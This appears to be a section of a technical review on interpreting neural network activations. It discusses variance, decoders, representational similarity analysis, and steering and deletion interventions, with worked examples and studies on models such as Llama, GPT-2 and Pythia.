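typicality of item *i* = (1/*Ps*) Σₘ *u*ₘ*o*ₘ

*P* is the number of items, *o*ₘ is the item's value for property *m*, and *u*ₘ is the prototype's value. The prototype is an average of all items weighted by their typicality, so the training data determine both.

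By this definition, the most typical items are the most extreme ones. If the birds' centre is at 2 on the axis between fish and birds, a sparrow at 3 and a penguin at 1 are equally close to it, but the sparrow is more typical. It also produces a stronger output for the properties that distinguish birds from fish. An analyst who ranks items by distance from the centre would miss this difference.

### Categorical perception

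People find it easier to tell apart two sounds or colours from different categories than two from the same category, even when the physical difference is equal. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, looked for the same effect in hidden units. They first trained a network to reproduce its inputs, then trained it to sort them into two categories, and compared the average distances between activation vectors:

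separation = between-category distance after category training − before

compression = within-category distance after category training − before

Category training generally moved the categories apart and drew their members together. The effect was stronger when fewer input features depended on the category. When most features did, the categories were far apart before category training. When very few did, the network suppressed so many irrelevant features that all distances shrank. This increased the compression within categories but reduced the separation between them. Changes in average distance therefore also depend on the overall scale of the activations.

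Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, used probe items that changed gradually from one category to another, such as a handwritten 4 that turned into a 9. Before training, the distance between the activation vectors of neighbouring images was roughly constant along the sequence. After training, it peaked at the category boundary, and the peak was sharper in deeper layers. In a network that classified cats and dogs, however, the early layers responded most to the animal's tongue sticking out, a visible change unrelated to the category.

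This stretching is useful because a small change can alter the correct answer near the boundary but not well inside a category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also compared the full distributions of distances within and between categories, using a statistic that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, the statistic rose with depth after training but was flat across layers in an untrained copy. The trained network's early layers scored about the same as the untrained network's.

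### The collapse of categories in late layers

Compression can go much further with long training. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's activation vectors for each category move towards a single point. The network's answers then match those from assigning each item to the category with the nearest centre. Rangamani and colleagues reported in 2023 that the spread within categories, relative to the distance between them, also shrinks gradually in earlier layers.

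Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, tested how many principal components are needed to tell categories apart. They used a ResNet-18 that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 92.5% accuracy. At each of its eight blocks of layers, they standardised the activations and kept the first few principal components. They then used these components to classify new images by the nearest category centre, by the ten nearest neighbours and with a linear decoder.

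Up to the fourth block, adding components affected the three methods differently. Nearest-centre accuracy levelled off at about 100 components. Nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at about the same number and then fell substantially, probably because each further component added noise to the distances. The linear decoder kept improving, so the low-variance components still held information about the categories.

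Nearest-centre assignment didn't benefit from that information. It found the low-variance match signal in the four-unit example because the match centres there differ only along unit 3. The centres of photograph categories differ along many components, and the high-variance components dominate the distances. A linear decoder can compensate by giving low-variance components larger weights.

From the fifth block on, all three methods matched the network's own accuracy with ten or fewer components. Harley and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories have collapsed by then. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that 90% explained only 20–40% of the variance.

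The rest of the variance can still be related to the categories. Suppose each of ten categories had collapsed to a single point, with all the points equally far from one another. The points would span nine dimensions, each with about 11% of the variance. Two or three of these dimensions would hold only 22–33% of the variance, but the ten points would usually remain distinct in them. The other dimensions would also reflect differences between the categories, but they would usually not be needed to tell the categories apart.

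Harley and colleagues tested one network on one set of images. Abrahao found that most of the variance in language models lies between contexts with the same next token, so these models are far from collapsed by the same standard.

### Categories spread over many units

A category can become harder to see in single units while remaining clear in the layer as a whole. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which players report which of four directions a central bird faces while ignoring the birds around it. They fitted a separate seven-layer network to the choices and response times of each of 75 players.

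A linear decoder identified the central bird's direction with 27% accuracy in the first layer, where chance was 25%, and at least 97% in the fourth. Accuracy stayed high in the fifth and sixth layers, but single units carried less information about the direction on average. Fewer units responded most strongly to one direction, and the activations spread over more dimensions. In the last layer, single-unit information rose sharply again. An analyst who inspected units one at a time would have concluded that the network was losing information about the direction in the fifth and sixth layers.

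The data were partly the cause. Networks trained only to give correct answers kept more of the information in single units. The networks fitted to people also had to reproduce the effects of irrelevant details, such as the birds' layout, on response times.

### Testing whether a boundary holds under new conditions

A decoder can identify a category even if the network doesn't encode it in a general way. For example, the network might have a separate code for "facing left" in every arrangement of birds. To test for this, the analyst fits a category boundary on items from one condition and applies it to probe items from another.

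Jaffe and colleagues fitted decoders on trials where the surrounding birds all faced one way and tested them on trials where those birds faced other ways. They did the same for the birds' layout and position on the screen. Accuracy started near chance and rose with depth, so the deeper layers had a more general code for direction. But when the surrounding birds' direction differed between fitting and testing, accuracy in the deepest layers was only about 60%. This fits the networks' behaviour, because their wrong answers usually matched the direction of the surrounding birds.

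From the fourth layer on, networks made more of the extra errors caused by the surrounding birds if they encoded those birds' direction and the central bird's direction along similar axes. How easily a decoder could read the surrounding birds' direction did not predict the number of these errors.

The test can also fail when a general code exists. In the four-unit example, suppose the analyst fits a boundary between matching and non-matching trials using only probe items from category A. The difference between the two centres is 4 on unit 2 and 2 on unit 3, so the boundary uses the score:

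4 × (unit 2) + 2 × (unit 3)

A positive score indicates a match. When the probe comes from category B, a target from A scores 4 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 6, and a target from B scores −6. Both answers are wrong, although unit 3 encodes match in the same way throughout.

The same boundary identifies the target item's category perfectly in both conditions. When the probe category is fixed, the target category and match coincide, and the boundary mostly follows whichever has more variance. The analyst should therefore change a condition that doesn't tie the category to another attribute.

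### Comparing networks by their distance matrices

Two networks may have different numbers of units, so an analyst can't always compare their activation vectors directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2008, compares the networks' distance matrices instead. The analyst presents the same items to both networks, calculates the distance between every pair of items in each network, and correlates the two sets of distances.

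RSA can miss a low-variance attribute. In the four-unit example without the noise, removing unit 3 changes the squared distances between the four kinds of trial from 20, 40 and 52 to 16, 36 and 52. The two distance matrices have a correlation of 0.997, even though unit 3 was the only unit that encoded the answer.

The opposite error also occurs. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks they had trained to output different pairs of attributes. Two networks that both computed parity looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy, linear attributes. The results were similar whether the researchers measured distance directly or by angle.

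A likely reason is the variety of ways to compute a hard attribute. The two pairs of units for computing XOR described earlier give these squared distances:

| Pair of inputs | "X or Y", "both" | "Only X", "only Y" | Copies of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two XOR networks compute the same function, but their matrices have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible. Each matrix has a correlation of 0 with that of the network that copies its inputs.

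### Equal functions with different similarity structures

Braun and colleagues showed in 2025 that one can apply any invertible transformation to the hidden activations of a linear network and undo it in the output weights without changing the output. In the four-unit example, multiplying unit 3 by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 would raise its share of the variance from 5% to 84%. Braun and colleagues also arranged the hidden activations into the shape of an elephant in a network that had learned a hierarchy of items. When they let the weights of two networks that computed different functions drift without changing those functions, the similarity score moved in and out of statistical significance at random.

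Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended this work to networks with a layer of nonlinear units. Adding, duplicating and rescaling units can greatly change the similarities between items without changing the function the network computes. For example, a new unit with an output weight of zero affects every distance but no output. The researchers found networks with exactly the same function and almost uncorrelated similarity matrices, as well as networks with different functions and highly correlated ones. Networks with more spare units have more room for such differences.

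This freedom disappears if the weights must also be as small as possible. For example, if an input weight and an output weight must multiply to 4, the sum of their squares is 8 when both are 2, but 17 when they are 1 and 4. Keeping the weights small therefore balances the two layers, and makes a signal's size in the hidden layer depend on its contribution to the output. In linear networks this makes the similarity matrix unique, and Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which the same holds for nonlinear ones. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks come close to this solution when training starts from small weights. Two networks trained this way had different activations in individual units but nearly identical similarity matrices. When training started from large weights, the matrices differed too.

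### Confounded items

A high similarity score between networks can come from the choice of items instead of the networks themselves. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one image network on ordinary photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position revealed the category. The networks trained on the copies performed at chance without the pixel.

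In one version, the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network encoded similarly. When the test images contained the pixels, the similarity score was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the pixels were in unrelated positions or when the test images lacked the pixels.

The same method worked with recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied only on a small patch matched the monkeys' distance matrix as well as a network trained on ordinary images. For human brain data, arranging the pixels by a simple hierarchy was enough, with animate categories near each other and inanimate ones elsewhere. Many features of real images follow such a hierarchy, since dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture. Dujmović and colleagues introduced these confounds themselves, so their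 results show that published similarities could arise this way, but not that they did.

### The case for similarity analysis

RSA has the advantage that it can compare a network with a brain, or two networks of different sizes, without matching up their units. It also ignores differences that may not matter, such as which units carry a signal. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defend this as a strength, because later stages can often read out the same information however it is spread over the units. On one philosophical view, a representation consists of the relations between items, so two systems with the same distances represent the items in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even on this view the score depends heavily on the choice of items.

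There is also reason to expect that matching distance matrices often reflect a real similarity in representations. Braun and colleagues linked task-specific representations to robustness to noise in the weights. If brains and trained networks both need this robustness, they should arrive at similar structures for the same task. Saxe and colleagues speculate that efficient learning of this kind could explain why humans and monkeys have such similar distance matrices for pictures of objects.

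These arguments support using RSA to compare similarity structure, but not mechanisms. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing several sets of items, running controlled experiments to rule out confounds and combining RSA with other methods.

Separating a similarity matrix into individual dimensions before testing them can also help detect low-variance attributes. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) compares this approach with standard RSA on dimensions that describe everyday objects. Standard RSA was much worse at detecting low-variance dimensions, such as whether an object is fluffy or orange, than broad ones, such as whether it is food or an animal. Testing each dimension separately kept detection rates high for both.

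## Testing whether the network uses what the analysis finds

Variance shares, plots, decoders and similarity scores describe a layer's activations. To find out whether the network uses what these methods reveal, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. How much a direction affects the output often doesn't match how much variance it explains. But researchers usually use the methods they are checking to choose what to change, so they can confirm one cause and overlook others.

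### Variance, decodability and use

An attribute can explain much of a layer's variance, be recovered by a decoder, or be used by the network, but none of these implies the others. In the four-unit example, suppose the output unit receives input only from unit 3. Suppose also that an analyst deletes one signal at a time by setting its unit to zero.

| Signal | Share of variance | Accuracy of a linear decoder | Network's accuracy without the signal |
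|---|---|---|---|
| Probe item's category (unit 1) | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise (unit 4) | 30% | nothing to decode | 100% |
| Target item's category (unit 2) | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Match (unit 3) | 5% | 100% | 50% |

A linear decoder recovers all three attributes perfectly, so its accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses. Ranking the attributes by variance is misleading here, because the only one that affects the answer comes last.

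Whether the network uses a signal depends on the weights that follow the layer, so the layer's activations alone can't settle the question. Imagine another network with exactly the same activations in these four units but no connection from unit 3 to the output. Instead, two further units compute:

*a* = max(0, *u*₁/3 + *u*₂/2)

*b* = max(0, −*u*₁/3 − *u*₂/2)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the activations of units 1 and 2. The sum *a* + *b* is 2 on every matching trial and 0 on every other trial, so this network also answers correctly, without using unit 3. Every variance share, plot and decoder score for the four units is the same in both networks.

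A network can also use an attribute in one layer but not in the next. Earlier layers need the probe item's category to compute the match, even if later layers don't use it. A network may never use other information, such as the trace in Llama's activations of when the model learned each alias.

### Controls for decoders

A decoder can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. One check is to refit the decoder on random labels. If the test items are all new, its accuracy should fall to chance. But words recur in text, and a powerful decoder can memorise a label for each word. To test for this, the analyst can give each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. If the decoder predicts these labels almost as well as the real ones, it is probably recognising words.

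Another check is to give the decoder the raw input instead of the network's activations. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, scored 636 short sentences from −5 for despair to +5 for compassion and peace. Linear decoders then predicted the scores from the activations of five language models, with an R² of 0.63–0.79 on new sentences. A decoder given only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 0.44, so more than half of the R² could be achieved without a language model.

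An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much a decoder can recover before the network has learned anything. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the easy attribute was decodable before training, so decoding it afterwards does not show what training added. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) applied this control to nine image networks. It used decoders to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from the layer's output. It compared each trained layer with a randomly weighted layer that received the same patches, and the difference between the two varied from network to network.

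A random layer differs from a trained one in many ways, so the researchers also copied individual properties of the trained weights onto random ones. Copying the directions the trained weights respond to usually made the input easier to reconstruct, while copying how often each trained unit is active made it harder. So a small difference between a trained and an untrained network can hide larger changes that cancel out.

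Some researchers prefer the simplest decoder, so that a good score reflects the activations, while others prefer the most powerful, because a weak decoder underestimates the information available. Spiridonov and colleagues started with a linear decoder and added increasingly wide nonlinear parts. Wider decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input. But in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained layer and a random one, switching from the linear decoder to the widest did not change which layer appeared to preserve more. A comparison between networks can thus depend less on the choice of decoder than either network's score does.

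A powerful decoder can compute an attribute on its own, which is a drawback when testing whether the network uses that attribute. If unit 3 did not exist, a nonlinear decoder could still work out the match from units 1 and 2, and an analyst might credit the layer with a computation that only the decoder had done.

### Truth directions

A property can be decodable from a language model's activations even if it accounts for little of their variance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements. At each layer, they trained a linear decoder to tell the two apart from the activations at the last token. The decoder's weights define a "truth direction". At layer 25 of 32, this direction accounted for between 0.5% and 29% of the variance, depending on the kind of statement.

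| Kind of statement | Variance along the truth direction | Separation of true from false |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | almost perfect |
| One fact, such as the country a city is in | 17.0% | almost perfect |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | almost perfect |
| How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% | almost perfect |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% | moderate |
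| Sum with one operation | 1.0% | good |
| Sum with three operations | 0.5% | poor |

The direction for two joined facts holds nine times as much variance as the one for counting two cities, yet the decoders separate true from false almost perfectly for both. The directions for counting five cities and for one-step sums hold almost the same share of the variance, but the decoder does better on the sums. For five cities, it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

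The variance along a direction includes both the gap between the categories and the scatter within them. Decoding accuracy depends on the size of the gap relative to the scatter, while the share of variance depends on how large both are compared with the variation in the rest of the layer. In the four-unit example, adding normally distributed noise with a variance of 4 to unit 3 would raise that unit's share of the variance from 5% to 21%, but the accuracy of decoding from its sign would fall from 100% to 69%. For three-step sums, most of the 0.5% is probably scatter too, so truth explains even less of the variance.

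A decoder can also predict a label through a different attribute. In layers 4–10, the decoder trained on single facts classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. On negated facts, it rated almost all true statements as false and almost all false ones as true. Its direction in those layers therefore didn't encode truth in general. From the middle layers on, the direction worked for both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers, so their results don't show whether Llama uses any of these directions to judge a statement.

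### Comparison with random directions

A share of 1% is well above average for Llama, where a random direction in the 4,096 dimensions holds only 0.02% of the variance on average. Zhao compared the directions learned by decoders of sentence scores with 500 random directions. In the five models, the learned direction held 1.6–4.8% of the variance, more than any of the random ones. The random directions averaged between 0.05% and 0.26%, as expected from dividing the variance equally among the dimensions.

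This test is easy to pass. When a layer has hundreds of dimensions, a random direction's share of the variance is rarely far from the average, so any direction with several times the average share will exceed all 500. A direction fitted to shuffled scores is a better baseline. In Zhao's models, such directions held more variance than random ones, probably because ridge regression, the method used to fit them, penalises large weights and so favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. The direction fitted to the real scores held more variance than either the random or the shuffled-score directions.

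Zhao then deleted the learned direction and trained new decoders on what was left. In Qwen2.5-3B, the decoding R² fell from 0.78 to 0.27, although the deleted direction accounted for only 4.8% of the variance. Deleting a direction fitted to shuffled scores left R² at 0.78. This is good evidence that much of the decodable information lies along one direction. But the test measures what a new decoder can recover, so the result would have been the same even if the model did not use that direction.

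### Shifting and deleting directions

To test use, the researcher has to let the rest of the network run on the changed activations. A common method starts with the difference between two category centres, *v* = *g*_A − *g*_B. The researcher runs the network on a new item as far as the chosen layer, replaces the activation vector *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

and lets the remaining layers compute the output. The number α sets the size and sign of the shift. If the network uses the attribute, a large enough shift towards A should make it treat items from B as if they belonged to A. Outputs for other attributes should stay the same.

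Suppose the output in the four-unit example depends only on unit 3. Subtracting the difference between the centres of the matching and non-matching trials from a matching trial then moves unit 3 from +1 to −1 and reverses the answer. Shifting a trial along unit 1 by the difference between the probe categories doesn't change the answer, even though this shift is three times as long.

Deletion instead removes all variation along a direction. With *v̂* as the direction scaled to length 1 and *m* as the average activation vector, the formula is:

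*x*′ = *x* − ((*x* − *m*) · *v̂*)*v̂*

To test whether the network uses a direction, researchers can delete the variation along it by setting every item to the average position. Some researchers set every item to zero instead. If a unit normally takes the values 102 and 98, zero is far outside its usual range, and the output may change only because later layers have never received such a value. Repeating the test with random or shuffled-label directions shows how much damage any deletion would cause.

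In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues tested one of their networks, trained on an easy and a hard attribute, by shifting its activations. Shifting them along the easy attribute's difference vector reversed the network's answer about that attribute for every item, without changing any answer about the hard one. Shifting them along the hard attribute's vector reversed the hard answers instead, and affected the easy answers only when the shift was extremely large. The network therefore used both signals and kept them separate, although one explained about ten times as much variance as the other.

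Reversing the easy answers took a shift about three times as long as reversing the hard ones, because the easy attribute's category centres are about three times as far apart. The hard attribute isn't more important just because it needs a smaller shift. Ranking attributes by how much the output changes for a shift of fixed length would put the hard attribute first, but the two would tie if each shift were as long as the attribute's own difference vector. The smaller distance between the hard attribute's centres may still matter in practice, since a disturbance of a given size is more likely to reverse the hard answer.

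### A deletion that made the fault worse

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested whether a decodable direction caused a temporary fault in Pythia-160M. The model had to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. At step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model scored the right name above the repeated one on 31.7% of 300 prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Later in training it was almost always right.

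The activations at the second "John" seemed to contribute to the model's error. When the researchers replaced them in three layers with random vectors of the same length, the model's average preference switched to the correct name. A linear decoder could also detect from the activations at this position whether the name had occurred before. If the direction the decoder used was causing the error, as seemed plausible, subtracting it should have helped.

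| Amount of the direction subtracted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| 0.5 | 29.7% |
| 1 | 29.0% |
| 2 | 27.0% |
| 4 | 23.0% |

The fault got worse with every increase in the amount subtracted. Subtracting random directions, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, or one perpendicular to the decoder's direction changed little, so the decline wasn't caused by general damage to the model. The decoder's direction did affect the answer, but it seems to have helped the model slightly, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. The effect is modest, about 26 prompts out of 300 at the largest subtraction, and the researchers fitted the direction on the same prompts they used for the test.

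Dahiya and Blondin traced the fault to a group of 21 attention heads that copied the repeated name. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated, and the model's preference shifted towards the right answer. When they changed which name the heads received from the first mention, the heads supported the new name instead, so the heads were carrying the name's identity.

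To check that the choice of heads mattered, the researchers made the same replacement in 200 other sets of heads with similar attention patterns and outputs. In Pythia-160M, the selected heads had about 20 times the largest effect among these sets. In a separately trained copy of the model, the largest effect among the matched sets was almost as large as that of the selected heads. A comparison with random heads might not have revealed how weak the evidence from that copy was.

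How a network uses a signal can also change during training. Activations at the second "John" made the model's predictions worse earlier in training, but by the end the model depended on them. Replacing them with random vectors at that point ruined its preference for the right name.

### Simplified networks

Researchers can also test a whole set of directions at once by keeping them and deleting the rest. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained to close brackets in the right order. In a transformer, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and a token attends most to tokens whose keys best match its query. The researchers collected the second layer's keys and queries for 1,000 training sequences, then kept only the leading directions of these vectors, which they found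 with a method closely related to principal component analysis.

The simplified transformers made almost the same predictions as the originals on familiar patterns of brackets, even with only four of the 32 dimensions. On unfamiliar patterns, the originals were still almost always right, but the simplified versions often gave different answers. The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was nested at an odd or an even depth. This was enough for familiar patterns, but unfamiliar ones required finer distinctions, which lay in directions with less variance.

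The simplified transformers failed on new data, but an analyst who tested them only on familiar data would have concluded that four dimensions explain the behaviour. Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. The first is that the leading directions came from familiar data, so including new kinds of sequences in the analysis might have helped. The second is that a network can encode a feature weakly even though it needs that feature to generalise.

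Larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code showed a similar gap. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed the predictions more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. But there was no clear gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also help to predict brackets.

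A simplification can also misrepresent a network by performing better than it does. In the bracket transformers, the researchers replaced ordinary attention, which is spread over several tokens, with attention to only the best-matching token. This version closely matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

### Keeping 95% of the variance in GPT-2

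The same kind of test had a much larger effect in GPT-2. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a preprint from the compression company fraQtl, reduced the activations in blocks 3–8 to their leading principal components. It reports perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

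| Components kept | Share of total variance | Share outside the two largest components | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | about 50% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | about 90% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | about 99% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 100% | 47 |

The third column allows for the two components that held 90% of the variance after block 3, assuming that two components held the same share after the other blocks. Massive activations probably account for most of that 90%, because Delisle and Tan found that GPT-2's first component no longer dominates when the first token is left out. Keeping 95% of the total variance may therefore mean keeping only half of the variance that isn't due to a few huge values.

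Massive activations are only part of the explanation, because perplexity still tripled when the model kept 256 components, which held about 99% of the remaining variance. Some of this increase may come from errors that build up across the six blocks. In another of Salfati's experiments, replacing five blocks in turn with linear approximations raised perplexity by 151, whereas replacing only the last block of a larger model, Mistral 7B, raised it by 1.7. Repeating the projection in a single block, with the first token left unchanged, would help separate these causes.

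The experiment shows that GPT-2 depends on its low-variance directions. Deleting the dominant component from a running model can also do serious damage, so high-variance directions can matter too, although the title might suggest otherwise. The table has no results for any other set of eight directions, which might have done just as badly as the leading components.

Salfati's other evidence comes from Mistral 7B. He looked for the 128 directions halfway through the model that best predict the activations at its end, and found that they overlapped by only 4% with the 128 leading principal components. Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by about 3%. However, he used canonical correlation analysis, which largely evens out differences in variance before looking for correlations. It is therefore unlikely to favour high-variance directions, so the low overlap is less surprising than it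 seems.

### Whether interventions settle the matter

Researchers can use variance to suggest candidate signals, then intervene on them to test which ones the network uses. In their 2025 perspective, Lampinen and colleagues agree that interventions provide stronger evidence, but point out that researchers usually find the candidates with regression, principal component analysis or clustering. If those methods miss a low-variance signal, nobody tests it, so the list of causes may be incomplete even if each confirmed cause is real.

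A strong intervention can also hide other causes, a problem known as causal preemption. In the four-unit example, suppose the output unit adds unit 3 to another copy of the match signal, also +1 or −1, from an unexamined part of the network. On a matching trial the sum is +2. Deleting unit 3 leaves the sum at +1, so the answer is still right and unit 3 looks unnecessary. Subtracting 10 from unit 3 makes the sum −8 and reverses the answer, so unit 3 looks like the only cause. Both conclusions are wrong. Subtracting 2, the normal difference between the categories, makes the sum 0, which reveals that another input is offsetting unit 3's changed value.

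In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found similar problems in GPT-2 small on the same task of choosing between two names. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the last token and looked for directions that were much more active when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. Fifteen such directions accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, but deleting all fifteen reduced the model's accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%.

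Each direction responds mainly to one name, so on any given prompt the deletion removes little more than the direction for the right answer. Deleting that direction alone reduced the model's preference for the right name by about a fifth, so it was a partial cause of that preference.

The way Munigety chose the directions also affected what he found. He had ranked them using 16 names, and when he tried eight new ones, none of the ten top-ranked directions was the most active for any of them. Three other directions, which had not stood out in the original search, were the most active instead. Among the top ten, directions that distinguished more sharply between right and wrong answers tended to have smaller effects when deleted (correlation −0.56). With only ten directions, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence that selective directions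 matter less, and it does not support choosing candidates by selectivity.

The effects also depended on the wording of the prompts. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the directions were still active for the same names, but deleting the directions had less than half the effect it had with the original wording. A model that uses a direction for one kind of sentence may therefore rely on it less for another.

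Restoring a signal has the same limitation as deleting one. A signal can be sufficient to produce the answer without being the only one that contributes to it. Munigety ran GPT-2 on pairs of prompts that differed only in the names, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other. Copying one head's output transferred the whole difference in the model's preference between the two names, but copying a second head's output transferred about a third of it, and copying another's pushed the preference the opposite way.

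Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts of it the known signals account for. This would work well in their network with an easy and a hard attribute, because an analyst who had found only the easy signal would notice that shifting it never changes the hard answers, and would know that another signal remained to be found. The check is much harder in a language model, whose possible inputs and outputs are too varied to list.
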